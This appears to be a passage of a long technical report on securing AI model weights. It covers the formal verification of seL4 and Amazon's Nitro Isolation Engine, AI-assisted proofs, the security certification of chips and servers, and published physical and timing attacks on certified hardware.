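### How a proof covers every input

*seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel* gives a small example of a bug that tests can miss. A program takes two whole numbers, x and y. If x is less than y, it divides x by y, and otherwise it divides y by x. The program passes two tests, one with x = 4 and y = 2 and one with x = 8 and y = 16, which together run every line and take both branches. But it crashes if x is 0 and y is −1, or the other way round, because it then divides by zero.

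Proving that the program never fails requires showing that y is not zero whenever x is less than y, and that x is not zero otherwise. Neither is true, so the proof fails at these two bugs. It also fails at a third bug, which a tester could more easily miss. Dividing −2,147,483,648 by −1 gives a result that is one too large for a 32-bit variable.

Suppose the programmer now makes the program reject everything except positive numbers. If x is less than y, the program divides by y, which is positive and so can't be zero. Otherwise it divides by x, which is also positive. Dividing one positive whole number by another never gives a result larger than the first, so the overflow can't happen either. This argument covers about 4.6 × 10^18 pairs of 32-bit numbers, which would take 146 years to test at a billion a second. A proof could cover the 2^128 inputs of the accelerator's access check in the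 same way.

### What a proof takes for granted

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, raises three doubts about its own proofs of cryptographic code in a slide presentation (AWS, 2026). The specification might not capture what users need, the mathematical model might differ from the actual machine, and the tools that check the proof might contain a mistake.

A mistake in the checking tools is the least worrying risk. The seL4 team used Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant whose small core checks every step. Anyone who distrusts that core could write an independent checker in a few hundred lines of code.

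Specifications are a bigger problem, because nobody can prove that a specification captures everything its users wanted when what they wanted exists only informally. With positive inputs, the example program can return only 0 or 1, because whole-number division drops the fraction. The program is probably useless, but the proof that it never fails is still valid. Likewise, a key manager could provably release keys only to machines on an approved list while letting a single bribed administrator edit the list.

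A proof about software also relies on a description of how the processor behaves, which may not hold if the chip has a fault or an attacker physically interferes with it. The usual description of a processor's instructions omits how long they take, so a proof based on it can't rule out an attacker inferring a secret from timing unless someone adds timing to the description. Many proofs also assume the system is already running in a correct state, so the boot code that creates this state needs its own proof.

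### What the seL4 team proved

When the team finished its first proof in 2009, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which is written directly in the processor's instructions. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C. It left out the assembly code and 1,200 lines of boot code, according to Trustworthy Systems.

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel: an abstract specification of what each operation does, a more detailed specification of how it does it, and the C code. For example, when the kernel chooses which program to run next, the abstract specification allows it to pick any program that is ready. The detailed specification has it search queues in order of priority, and the C code implements that search with the kernel's real data structures. The team proved that each version does only what the version above it allows. The proof assumes that user programs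 can do anything to the memory they can access, so it also holds for malicious programs.

If the assumptions are true, no input can crash the kernel, overflow one of its buffers or make it run injected code. The team later proved that seL4 can enforce confidentiality, integrity and availability between programs. Heiser (2026) explains in *seL4* that the team also no longer has to assume the compiler is correct, because it checked that the compiled program behaves as the C code does.

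While proving the C code correct, the team found 160 bugs, of which tests and other analysis had found only 16. It had already made about 500 changes to the two specifications, roughly half to fix errors in the algorithms or design. The comparison with testing somewhat overstates the advantage of proof, because few people had used the kernel by then, but many of the bugs could have crashed it or opened a security hole.

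The proof leaves several gaps that matter for a machine that serves weights. It applies to a kernel running on one processor core, while server processors have dozens, and the team is still working on a multi-core version. Heiser also says that the proofs can't exclude leaks through timing, and that "all bets are off" if the hardware is faulty or someone manipulates it. seL4 has no device drivers, file system or network software, so anyone building a product on it has to supply these and ensure they are trustworthy or confined.

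### Why the costs per line differ

The seL4 team has published several cost figures for its work that cover different things. The table converts them to dollars at $200,000 per person-year, the rate used in the previous section, and divides by 8,700 lines to give a cost per line.

| What the figure includes | Person-years | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|
| Design, code, proof, research and new tools | About 25 | About $575 |
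| The same without reusable tools and libraries | About 13.5 | About $310 |
| Estimate for a similar kernel, using the existing tools | 8 | About $185 |
| Estimate for an ordinary kernel of this size, with no proof | 4 | About $90 |

*Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (microkerneldude, 2016), a post on Heiser's blog, puts the cost of seL4 at under $400 a line without one-off tools, a figure that fits the second row. The post concludes that proof is already much cheaper than Green Hills' $1,000 a line, but it also says that the $1,000 includes evaluation and certification. The seL4 figure covers neither, so a vendor who wanted a certificate for a proved kernel would still have to pay a laboratory.

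Changing verified code also takes extra proof work. Adding one simple operation to seL4 took a day of programming and less than a week of proof. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions that much of the proof depended on, and repairing the proof took about a person-year. An owner who expects to add features often should plan for this work.

### Effort grows with the square of the specification

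Heiser argues that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. This is mostly because of invariants, facts that must always hold, such as "no two objects overlap in memory." Every operation has to preserve every invariant, so a kernel with twice as many of each has four times as many combinations to prove. In the first stage of seL4's proof, invariants took 80% of the effort.

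If a specification of size n takes effort n², one ten times as large takes (10n)² = 100n². Dividing the system into k equal modules can at best reduce the effort to 1/k of the original, because each module takes (n/k)² and all k together take k × (n/k)² = n²/k. The table starts from the 11 person-years the team spent on the proof specific to seL4.

| Specification, compared with seL4's | Proved in one piece | Split into modules of seL4's size, at best |
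|---|---|---|
| Same size | 11 person-years | 11 person-years |
| 10 times | 1,100 person-years | 110 person-years |
| 100 times | 110,000 person-years | 1,100 person-years |

The last column is optimistic, as Heiser acknowledges. The modules' specifications are almost always longer in total than the original specification, because each module also needs a description of how it interacts with the others. Some systems can't be divided much. The functions of a minimal kernel depend heavily on one another, so seL4 gained little from modularity.

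The rule is only a rough guide to any particular case. Adding interrupts and other features to seL4's prototype increased its code by 37% and the total proof effort by about 32%. If effort had grown with the square of code size, it would have increased by about 88%. The small change that took a person-year required 17% of the original effort, compared with about 10% under the same rule. Code length is also an imperfect measure of a specification's size, since a long program with a simple job may be easier to verify than a short one with many special cases.

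Still, the rule gives designers a strong reason to build from small parts. LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, runs each driver and service as a separate program, most with fewer than 500 lines of code. Its driver for one network controller has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 in Linux. Early trials suggest that automated tools can verify components this small. An older Linux driver can run inside its own virtual machine, where a flaw in it can't compromise the rest of the system.

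Modularity probably also helped with BilbyFS, a file system that the same research group built. Proving two of its functions took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4, according to microkerneldude. The two functions total only 500 lines, though, and modularity can't explain the whole difference because the group also wrote BilbyFS in a language designed for verification.

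### Amazon's isolation engine

Amazon has applied the same idea to a commercial cloud. A hypervisor is software that divides one server into virtual machines. Amazon's Nitro Hypervisor did this for years, but it also contained device drivers and business logic, and its designers had not planned for a proof. For servers with the new Graviton5 processor, engineers moved the code that isolates virtual machines into a separate core, the Nitro Isolation Engine. Mulligan (2025) described the engine to other researchers that December in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, and Amazon has since put it into general service.

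In the design described in Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, the hypervisor still decides when to create a virtual machine, how much memory to give it and when to run it, but it can no longer access a customer's data directly. It has to send a request to the isolation engine, which checks every request before acting. A mistake in the hypervisor's scheduling code might therefore slow a customer's virtual machine, but it should not expose the customer's memory.

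The engineers wrote the engine in a restricted form of the programming language Rust, without features that make proofs difficult. Their model and proof have 330,000 lines, which Isabelle/HOL checks. The proof establishes four things:

- The code does what its specification says.
- It never stops with a runtime error.
- It makes no memory mistakes, such as buffer overflows.
- It keeps each virtual machine's data confidential and intact.

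The engineers define confidentiality by comparing two imaginary servers that hold different secrets but look the same to an observer. After both servers take the same step, the observer must still be unable to tell them apart. If a step copied even one secret bit to a place the observer could read, the observer could distinguish the servers and the proof would fail.

Saidi describes the proof's limits in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*. So far it covers only the requests for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine, though Amazon intends to extend it to all the engine's major components that affect security. The proof also assumes that the hardware and the Rust compiler are correct, whereas the seL4 team has checked its compiler's output. Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs, but until they do, customers mostly have to rely on Amazon's description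 of the specification.

Amazon calls this engine the first formally verified hypervisor in a commercial cloud. Columbia researchers had already verified a hypervisor, SeKVM, for machines with several processors (Columbia Engineering, 2021), so Amazon's achievement is the deployment. An AI company could use such an engine to keep its virtual machine separate from others on the host processor. It would still need evidence about the accelerators, because the engine's proof doesn't cover how a GPU's firmware protects the memory that holds readable weights.

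### Whether AI lowers the cost

People wrote nearly all of seL4's proof by hand, with more than 20 lines of proof for every line of C. AI systems can now write much of this kind of proof. A small program checks each proof and rejects wrong ones, no matter who or what wrote them. This makes writing proofs a safer use of AI than asking a model whether code looks secure.

RAND's AI security centre is funding a test called HighVoltage. Galois' *High Voltage* says two companies will try to verify the roughly 1,200 lines of code that set up a connection in WireGuard, a widely used encryption program in the Linux kernel. Galois is using an established set of tools, and Math, Inc. is using Lean, a newer proof language. They hope to reduce years of work to days or weeks. As of late August 2026, the project had plans but no results. Galois says that if the attempt fails, a detailed account of what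 went wrong would also be useful.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that in a larger project, its AlphaProof Code system had verified core encryption code from the messaging app Signal in four weeks. The proof covers the compiled program, so it doesn't depend on the compiler. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that AI agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean about the protocol and 5.3 million about the program's instructions. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), human experts reviewed every specification, and the agents marked 1% of the codebase for a second look. If "codebase" means the Lean code, people still had more than 60,000 lines to read. When the researchers put two old bugs back into the program, the system proved that each altered version was insecure.

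This is strong evidence that AI can speed up proofs of real software, but it doesn't show how much AI saves. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, citing Ars Technica, reports that DeepMind hasn't disclosed the cost, and that the project covered only parts of the protocol and benefited from Signal's own earlier proofs. Inc. Russia reports that in a different project, an AI tool verified the Signal protocol in half a day for less than $500. Three people had previously needed five months for a similar task, which would cost $250,000 at $200,000 a year each. But one of the tool's creators has since joined a company that sells automated verification, and one success on a task that people had already solved may not predict the cost of a new one.

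Encryption is also an unusually good subject for AI, because published standards define what the code should do. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how developers prove that new encryption code meets specifications derived from these standards. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, used existing libraries of cryptographic specifications and left the proofs to AI. Nobody outside the chip maker has a comparable specification for an accelerator's firmware, so someone would have to write one. Klein and his colleague June Andronick, who both worked on seL4, warn in Inc. Russia's report that specifications written by AI may create a false sense of security.

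*Toward a Formally Correct Simulator, Assembler, and Verifier* presents a formal model of Amazon's Trainium accelerator, a chip that Anthropic uses, in about 200,000 lines of Lean. The model defines what the chip's instructions do. It includes an assembler, which turns readable instructions into the chip's binary format, and a simulator, which runs programs according to the definitions. The work is unfinished and has only a few steps for translating higher-level programs so far. With such a model, engineers could eventually prove that a program for the chip computes the right result. To show that the host can't read the weights, they would also need proofs about the firmware and circuits that control access to memory.

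RAND proposes making that task easier by using simpler machines. Its SL5 data centres would run fixed software on components with only the features they need, and designers would apply formal methods to the most critical parts, from the initial concept down to the circuits. Fixed software avoids much of the work of repairing proofs, but it makes the facility less useful to a company that changes its models and tools every few weeks.

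### What credit certifiers give for a proof

seL4's proof goes further than EAL7 requires, since it extends to the code and the compiled program. Even so, the seL4 project's page on certification named no certificate for the kernel in August 2026, and the project would have every reason to advertise one. Its makers say only that the proofs give "a large boost" towards the Common Criteria's requirements for development.

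Development is only one of the six classes of assurance requirement listed on the page, so somebody would still have to pay for the rest of an evaluation. The maker of a finished product, such as a key manager, has more reason to pay than the developers of a free kernel that customers can't use on its own. A certificate for the product could then draw on the kernel's proof.

Safety certification also gives some credit for proofs. For aircraft software, the DO-333 supplement explains how formal methods can help meet the main standard, DO-178C. Developers must use a sound method and justify every assumption. Some proof tools may also need approval, and the seL4 project knew of no case where Isabelle/HOL had been approved. The car industry's ISO 26262 recommends formal verification at its two highest safety levels, but defines it loosely enough to include testing against a formally written specification.

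How much a proof would help the vendor of a weight server depends on the route to certification. Under NIAP's platform profile, a vendor can't claim more than the profile contains, so a proof would earn no extra recognition. In an evaluation with AVA_VAN.5, the evaluators could accept a sound proof as evidence about the kernel's code and spend more of their time attacking the parts that the proof assumes work correctly, such as the boot code, the processor and the vendor's configuration. If they found an attack through one of these that was rated at 24 points or less, the product would fail even if the proof was correct.

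## Which evaluated parts exist, and which are missing?

A laboratory evaluating a machine that serves model weights can save work by reusing existing certificates for the machine's parts. Smart-card chips and some data diodes have withstood tests that imitate strong attackers, but most server equipment has had much lighter tests. Nvidia has a FIPS 140-3 validation for one data-centre accelerator, the H100, but does not appear to have a Common Criteria certificate for any.

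### The parts and their certificates

The table gives examples, and some parts may have stronger certificates than those listed. A laboratory has tested each module marked "under review", but government reviewers are still checking the results, so the module has not passed yet.

| Part | Example | Evaluation | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart-card chip | Security controllers from Infineon and NXP | EAL6+ with AVA_VAN.5 | Several in the 2020s | Some in force |
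| Hardware security module | Utimaco u.trust Se-Series | FIPS 140-3 Level 3 | Not given | Validated |
| Data diode | ST Engineering 5282 and 5283 | EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5 | July 2022 | Valid until July 2027 |
| Data diode | Tenix Interactive Link | EAL7 | August 2005 | Expired September 2012 |
| Network encryptor | Ciena WaveLogic 5 Extreme modem | FIPS 140-3, level not listed | – | Under review, September 2026 |
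| Separation kernel | Green Hills INTEGRITY-178B | EAL6+ | 2008 | Archived |
| Separation kernel | SYSGO PikeOS | EAL5+ | Early 2020s | Probably in force |
| Hypervisor | Nvidia DRIVE OS (for cars) | EAL4+ | February 2026 | In force |
| Server operating system | SUSE Linux Enterprise Server 15 | EAL4+ | 2021 | Five-year term ends in 2026 |
| Complete server system | Dell VxRail 7.0 | EAL2+ | April 2025 | Valid until April 2030 |
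| Server processor | Security module for Nvidia's Vera | FIPS 140-3, level not listed | – | Under review, November 2026 |
| Management controller | HPE iLO 5 and iLO 6 | FIPS 140-3, level not listed | – | Under review, September 2026 |
| Accelerator | Nvidia H100 | FIPS 140-3 Level 2 | About late July 2026 | Validated |
| Network card | Amazon's Nitro card security engine | FIPS 140-3, level not listed | – | Final stage of review, June 2026 |
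| Links between accelerators | None known | – | – | – |

Makers of smart-card chips have the most experience with strong attackers, because anyone who steals a bank card can attack its chip in a workshop. A server could use a similar chip to store a key or sign the fingerprints of its firmware. The chip couldn't hold the weights, since it has at most a few megabytes of memory and a frontier model may need terabytes.

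A hardware security module is a larger sealed device that stores keys and encrypts data inside its own case, so it could form the core of a key manager. Utimaco's *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification* reports that one line of these modules was validated at Level 3, the level the SL5 standard requires for network encryptors.

Buyers of these modules still have to check the boundary. Crypto4A's *QASM Cryptographic Module FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* defines the boundary of the company's Level 3 module as its aluminium housing, with nothing inside excluded. But Crypto4A builds the module into appliances that also contain an Intel-based Linux computer, which connects directly to the module and is outside the boundary. An attacker who took over that computer should be unable to read the module's keys, but might be able to make the module use them after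 stealing a login. Crypto4A also marks the section on non-invasive attacks, such as measuring power use, as not applicable.

Many network encryptors have been sold with validation under the older FIPS 140-2, but under NIST's timetable, all of those certificates moved to a historical list in September 2026. The SL5 standard specifies FIPS 140-3. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), a copy of the official list of modules in process on 9 September, includes optical equipment from Ciena and Infinera that had not yet received the newer validation.

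### Data diodes

Data diodes can reach high evaluation levels because they do so little. ST Engineering's diode contains two separate circuit boards joined by an optical link. Only the sending board has a light source and only the receiving board has a sensor, so no software on the receiving side can send anything back over that link.

According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's certification report on the diode (2022), the evaluators repeated all of ST Engineering's tests and added one to check that a power failure could not defeat the one-way rule. They also tried two attacks, measuring the light output on the receiving side and the internal power lines for data leaking in the wrong direction, and found no exploitable flaw. The certificate assumes a physically secure site, trustworthy users and no other connection between the two networks.

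Tenix Datagate, an Australian company that BAE Systems later took over, obtained an American certificate at a much higher level, EAL7, for an earlier diode in 2005. sec-certs lists that certificate as archived, with an expiry date in September 2012. The Dutch company Fox-IT also obtained EAL7, with additions, for its own diode. The formal design work that EAL7 requires is feasible for a device that enforces one rule.

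A diode that let data into a weight server but not out would stop theft over the network, but the server also has to send answers. The designer can add a second diode for outgoing traffic, which keeps attackers from sending commands in through the outgoing link. Weights could still leave by the same route as the answers, so the designer also needs to cap the outgoing data rate.

### Separation software and ordinary servers

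Some large commercial machines have certificates above EAL4. IBM has taken PR/SM, the firmware that divides its mainframes into partitions, through several EAL5+ evaluations. IBM can supply the evidence the laboratory needs because it designs the processor, the firmware and much of the rest of the mainframe, whereas an AI server contains parts from many more companies. Smaller vendors can also reach EAL5+, as the German company SYSGO did with its separation kernel, PikeOS. seL4 has a deeper proof than either product but no certificate.

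Dell's VxRail, which combines servers, storage and virtualisation software, is closer to what an AI company might buy. The requirements that sec-certs extracted from its security target cover areas such as audit records, logins, encrypted connections and continued operation after a fault, but include none of the information-flow requirements that the Tenix diode had to meet. Its vulnerability analysis was done at AVA_VAN.2, which tests resistance to an attacker with Basic attack potential. The certificate gives a buyer evidence that the administrator's login works, but little evidence about whether one virtual machine can read another's memory.

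### What makers send to laboratories

The list of FIPS modules in process gives a rough idea of where makers spend their testing budgets. On 9 September 2026 it had 201 entries, 185 of them with public names. At least 22 were storage drives that encrypt their own contents, and 13 of these were Samsung's. Seven entries had "HSM" or "Hardware Security Module" in their names, and Nvidia had one entry.

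Encrypted storage is useful, but the chips that decrypt and use the weights need outside examination more, because the AI company can keep disks outside the trusted computing base by encrypting the weights before storing them. Few of those chips are on the list. AMD has two security coprocessors on it, but their code names, Granite Ridge and Phoenix2, belong to desktop and laptop processors.

HPE's entry is more relevant because its iLO chips are management controllers. A validation would cover the controller's encryption module, but it would not establish whether an attacker who got into the controller could replace the server's firmware.

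FIPS 140 reviews are slow. According to the sec-certs *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for Amazon's Nitro card security engine, the module had been on the Modules in Process (MIP) list for at least 377 days when it reached the final stage in June 2026, and its status was "Review Pending" for 301 of those days. The sec-certs *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for a module in an Intel network card shows at least 341 days on the list, 250 of them with the same status. Both modules spent most of that time waiting for government reviewers, so paying the laboratory more would not have helped much.

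Under the Common Criteria, the strictest vulnerability analysis is likewise concentrated in smart cards and related devices and is rare for general-purpose servers, partly because the EU scheme limits where laboratories may apply it.

### The H100's validation

Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPU has a FIPS 140-3 validation at Level 2 (certificate number 5446), according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* by Corsec, a consultancy that worked with Nvidia on the validation. *Cryptographic Testing*, the laboratory atsec's list of its own certificates, dates number 5445 to 28 July 2026, so the H100's certificate was probably issued that day or shortly afterwards. Nvidia had announced the H100 in March 2022, more than four years earlier, and had since released its successor, Blackwell.

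Level 2 requires evidence of tampering, such as a seal or coating that shows damage, but unlike Level 3, it does not require the module to erase its keys when someone opens it. An inspector might later find marks left by a thief who opened a Level 2 module, but the thief could already have the keys.

The validated module may also be smaller than the product. Thales TCT's *FIPS 140 Certifications* gives the example of a server in which only an internal card is validated. Nvidia's module is named after the whole GPU, but Corsec does not describe the module's boundary, which could include the whole board or mainly the parts that store keys and encrypt data.

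A FIPS laboratory tests cryptography wherever the boundary is, so the boundary matters less than it might seem. The laboratory does not test the claim that matters most to an AI company, which is that the host cannot read the accelerator's memory while a model is running. To check that claim, the company would need a Common Criteria evaluation whose security target includes it, or tests of its own.

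Nvidia has a second module in the queue, for its newer server processor, Vera. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for the "Vera PSC Cryptographic Module" shows it was still under review on 6 November 2026, after at least 77 days on the list. PSC probably stands for platform security controller, a small core that handles keys and secure start-up. If so, the validation would cover that core and provide little evidence about the rest of the processor, where an enclave might hold readable weights.

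### Nvidia's certified hypervisor

Nvidia has completed a deeper evaluation, but of software for cars. *Certification Report NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* (Brown, 2026) describes an EAL4+ certificate that a Dutch certification body issued in February. The product is a hypervisor for the DRIVE AGX Orin vehicle chip. The certificate covers four pieces of software, including the hypervisor's kernel, but not the chip itself.

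The evaluators repeated Nvidia's whole test plan and added a few tests. They also spent three weeks trying to break the product, one each on badly handled input, hidden functions and failures to check where data came from. They attacked only the software, under emulator conditions, and found no exploitable vulnerability. The "+" in EAL4+ stands for a requirement to fix reported flaws, so the vulnerability analysis is the standard one for EAL4, which covers only attackers with up to Enhanced-Basic attack potential.

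The public report states that the evaluation revealed no threats that the product's own functions fail to counter. This statement needs care, because the next sentence is a leftover drafting instruction telling the writer to keep it only if no assumptions about the environment help to counter threats. Elsewhere in the report, Brown tells customers that their environment must deal with threats and assumptions that the product does not cover. Readers can find these in the security target.

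The certificate shows that Nvidia can go through an EAL4 evaluation, which includes giving a laboratory its source code, but it provides no evidence about data-centre GPUs. The report's bibliography also lists audits of three Nvidia sites, in Reno and Santa Clara. Evaluating accelerator firmware would be a different and probably larger job, but Nvidia already has some experience with the process.

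### What the SL5 standard wants from an accelerator

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* gives a clearer idea of what an evaluation of an accelerator should cover. It calls for weights to arrive encrypted, become readable only inside the accelerator, and be encrypted again before anything leaves for memory the host can read. The table lists five features this requires, with the gaps the task force names in current chips.

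| Feature | Attack it should stop | Gap named |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in root of trust with its own identity, key storage and attestation | Someone passes off a false or altered accelerator as genuine | None specific |
| Memory isolation that the accelerator controls | An attacker who controls the host reads the weights | Blackwell depends on an enclave in the host processor |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Someone records the weights as they pass between chips | None specific |
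| Tamper protection for the computing cores and memory | Someone probes a chip that is holding readable weights | Makers of commercial chips exclude physical attacks |
| Checks that only authorised code runs | An intruder runs a program that copies the weights | Blackwell depends on an enclave in the host processor |

If the task force is right that Blackwell depends on the host, a vendor using it must include the host processor in the trusted computing base, even if the key manager releases the key directly to the GPU. The laboratory would then have to examine the processor's enclave as well as the GPU, or assume that the enclave works.

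NVIDIA's white paper on confidential computing with Hopper (the H100's generation) and Blackwell describes two ways for the host and the GPU to exchange data. One passes encrypted data through areas of shared memory called bounce buffers. The other gives the GPU direct access over an encrypted connection. Both protect data as it moves between the two chips, but they don't determine whether the host or the GPU controls who may read the GPU's memory.

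The tamper requirement also covers much more than the usual security core. Makers often put their strongest physical protection around the small area that stores keys, but the task force wants protection wherever readable data exists. The weights are mostly in the computing cores and the memory beside them, so an accelerator with an excellent certified key store could still fail this requirement. The task force leaves the exact mechanisms to each organisation's risk assessment, though it suggests that a chip might erase sensitive data when it detects tampering.

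It also describes a weakness that none of the five features removes, the composition attack, in which someone combines operations that are each permitted. For example, one authorised program might copy weights into a working area, and a second might export whatever that area contains. Checking the programs' signatures would not reveal the problem, because both are valid.

The task force considers two remedies promising. One is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend accelerators. It keeps the host processor out of the trusted computing base and has the firmware attest to each task and to the sequence of tasks. The other is to merge many small operations into a few larger programs and verify that these cannot leak weights, alone or together. An AI company could do that without the chip maker's help, but it would have to write and check the merged programs itself, and repeat the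 work when its models changed.

The missing hardware features will take longer. The task force warns that they need years of development and that buyers can influence a chip only before its maker settles on an architecture. A company that wants an accelerator with these features in 2029 would have to be negotiating for it now.

### Physical attacks on confidential computing

The makers' exclusion of physical attacks is a practical problem. In 2025, academic teams published several attacks on the enclaves in Intel and AMD server processors, including Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each attack, someone with physical access to the machine attached inexpensive equipment to the connection between the processor and its memory. This defeated protections that had held against attackers who controlled only the software.

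TEE.fail used equipment costing less than $1,000 to recover keys that processors use to sign attestations. It also showed that an attacker could use such a key to undermine the attestation of an Nvidia GPU attached to the machine. A key manager that relied on these attestations could release the decryption key for the weights to a machine with no working protection.

Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to stop attacks of this kind. This is accurate, but an AI company that rents a server may want to guard against the data centre's own staff. Until accelerators and processors resist such attacks, the company has to rely on guards, locked racks and inspections.

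An evaluation would help here only if the security target included physical access. Evaluators at AVA_VAN.5 would then have to score attacks on the memory connection, and the scores would be low because the equipment is cheap. If the security target excluded physical access, the laboratory could issue a favourable report on the same processor without trying any of these attacks.

### Why highly assured products became rare

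Buyers could once choose from a few general-purpose systems with very strict evaluations. In 1983, the US Department of Defense published the Orange Book, a set of criteria for trusted computers that ranked systems from D, the lowest, to A1. An A1 system had the same protections as one in the class below, B3, but its maker also had to specify the design formally and verify it against the security policy.

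Very few products earned an A1 rating. Honeywell's SCOMP was the first, in the mid-1980s, and network products from Boeing and Gemini Computers followed in the 1990s. Digital Equipment Corporation built a security kernel for its VAX computers to meet A1 and had customers test it, but cancelled the project in 1990 before the evaluation was complete. Too few customers had committed to buying it, and export controls would have limited sales abroad. The kernel also lacked features that customers had come to expect while Digital was building it.

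The government's purchasing rules gave makers little reason to go that far. A 1987 federal policy gave agencies five years to bring shared computers holding sensitive information up to class C2, which mainly required individual logins, control over who could open which files, and audit records. A company could satisfy most government customers with a C2 system. An A1 system would have taken years longer to produce, and few of those customers needed one.

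After the Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book, the NSA tried again to establish high assurance. In 2007 it completed a protection profile that required separation kernels to withstand the most capable attackers. Green Hills' INTEGRITY-178B met the profile in 2008 and was the only product that ever did. NIAP withdrew the profile in 2011, after the NSA had judged commodity hardware too complex for it. Other vendors then had no such profile to certify against in the American scheme.

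International recognition has not filled the gap, because members of the Common Criteria arrangement do not have to accept most of what a vendor proves above EAL2. A vendor that pays for an EAL6 evaluation of its separation kernel in one country may have to persuade each foreign government separately to accept the result.

Smart cards avoided this decline because their buyers insist on strict evaluations and order in large numbers. A $1 million evaluation adds one cent to the price of each card if the maker sells 100 million, but $2,000 to the price of each separation kernel licence if the vendor sells 500. Deeper evaluations can cost many times more, and the vendor has to pay before it knows how many customers it will have.

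Accelerators also sell in large numbers, at tens of thousands of dollars each, so a maker could easily spread the cost of an evaluation across them. No large buyer has insisted on one. FedRAMP requires FIPS-validated cryptography for cloud services, and Nvidia obtained a FIPS validation for the H100. But none of the rules for AI data centres described earlier requires an outside laboratory to test whether the host can read an accelerator's memory.

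## Does a certificate stay true after new attacks and updates?

Security chips have had stricter evaluations than almost any other part of a server, so their record is a good test of how reliable a certificate is years later. In 2017, 2019 and 2024, researchers recovered secret keys from certified chips by exploiting flaws that evaluators had missed.

### Three flaws in certified chips

The first flaw, ROCA, affected RSA, a widely used type of encryption whose keys depend on two large secret prime numbers. Finding such primes is slow on a small chip, so Infineon's library used a shortcut called Fast Prime. The primes it produced had a recognisable structure that let an attacker calculate a private key from the matching public key. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) warned that this was feasible for common key lengths, including 2,048 bits. Keys made elsewhere and loaded onto the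 chip were safe.

*TPM-FAIL* describes timing attacks on trusted platform modules (TPMs), the chips that store keys and sign attestations in most computers. Each signature uses a new secret number, and a chip from STMicroelectronics signed slightly faster when that number began with several zeros. Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues timed many signatures and calculated the signing key from the fastest ones. They also attacked Intel's TPM, which runs as firmware, and stole a server's key over a local network by timing 45,000 connections.

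*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes another timing flaw, this time in Infineon's signature code. Roche used a probe to pick up electromagnetic signals from the chip running that code. He began with a cheap smart card containing a similar chip, because he could load known keys onto it and study how the signals changed. He then extracted the key from a YubiKey, a popular login device. The project took two years, with long pauses.

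| | ROCA | TPM-Fail | EUCLEAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | EAL5+ | EAL4+ | AVA_VAN.4 for TPMs, AVA_VAN.5 for other chips |
| Age of the flaw when found | At least five years | Unknown; one affected certificate dates from 2018 | About 14 years |
| Evaluations that missed it | At least 16 certificates | Probably six certificates | About 80 evaluations |
| What the attacker needs | The public key and computing power | Fewer than 40,000 timed signatures | A few minutes with the opened device and about €10,000 of equipment |

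TPM-Fail clearly fell within the security claims that were evaluated, because the protection profile for TPMs requires resistance to timing attacks, as Moghimi and colleagues point out. EUCLEAK appears to have done so too. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) afterwards issued new certificates for three Infineon TPMs, which met the criteria only with updated software.

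ROCA is harder to classify. Infineon writes in *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* that BSI had certified Fast Prime as part of the library, and that nobody discovered a mathematical weakness during certification. The function was therefore inside the boundary. But Common Criteria evaluators don't assess weaknesses in encryption algorithms themselves, and Fast Prime was Infineon's own mathematical method, so finding the weakness may have been neither the laboratory's job nor the mathematicians'. Checking that each number was prime would not have revealed it.

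A certificate can also remain correct while a product built on the certified part fails. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes a smart card that used a certified library with two sets of functions, one secure and one fast but unprotected against attackers who measure power use. The card's software probably called the fast functions by mistake. The card was also certified, so its evaluators apparently missed the mistake too.

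These chips are tiny compared with an accelerator, and laboratories have decades of experience with them. Even a careful first evaluation of accelerator firmware would probably miss more.

### What the statistics show

Janovsky and colleagues also compared 5,356 Common Criteria certificates with the National Vulnerability Database, the American government's list of known flaws. They linked 362 certified products, about 7%, to at least one vulnerability.

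The true share is probably much higher, because the researchers' software could match only 684 of the certificates to a product name in the database, and more than half of those had a known vulnerability. For certified products other than smart cards, 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after certification. The other 41% were already public, though some vendors may have fixed them in the certified version without recording the fix in public documents.

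Higher assurance levels were associated with less severe vulnerabilities, but only very weakly with fewer vulnerabilities. The table gives the correlations, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a higher level always goes with lower severity or fewer vulnerabilities.

| | Number of vulnerabilities | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| EAL | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| AVA_VAN (vulnerability analysis) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
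| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |

This is some evidence that deeper evaluation prevents the worst flaws, but there are other explanations. Vendors tend to certify simple products at high levels, and a simple product may have fewer ways to fail badly. The correlations also leave out smart cards, because their makers rarely report flaws to the public database. The researchers found only two distinct smart card vulnerabilities, one of them ROCA, so the data can't show how well AVA_VAN.5 works where laboratories use it most.

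The study also doesn't compare certified products with similar uncertified ones, which would be the best test of whether certification helps. It counts flaws anywhere in a product, even in parts the vendor left out of the evaluation. A buyer might find that reasonable, since attackers can exploit those parts too, but it means the laboratory was not at fault for some of the flaws.

### How a flaw spreads through reused parts

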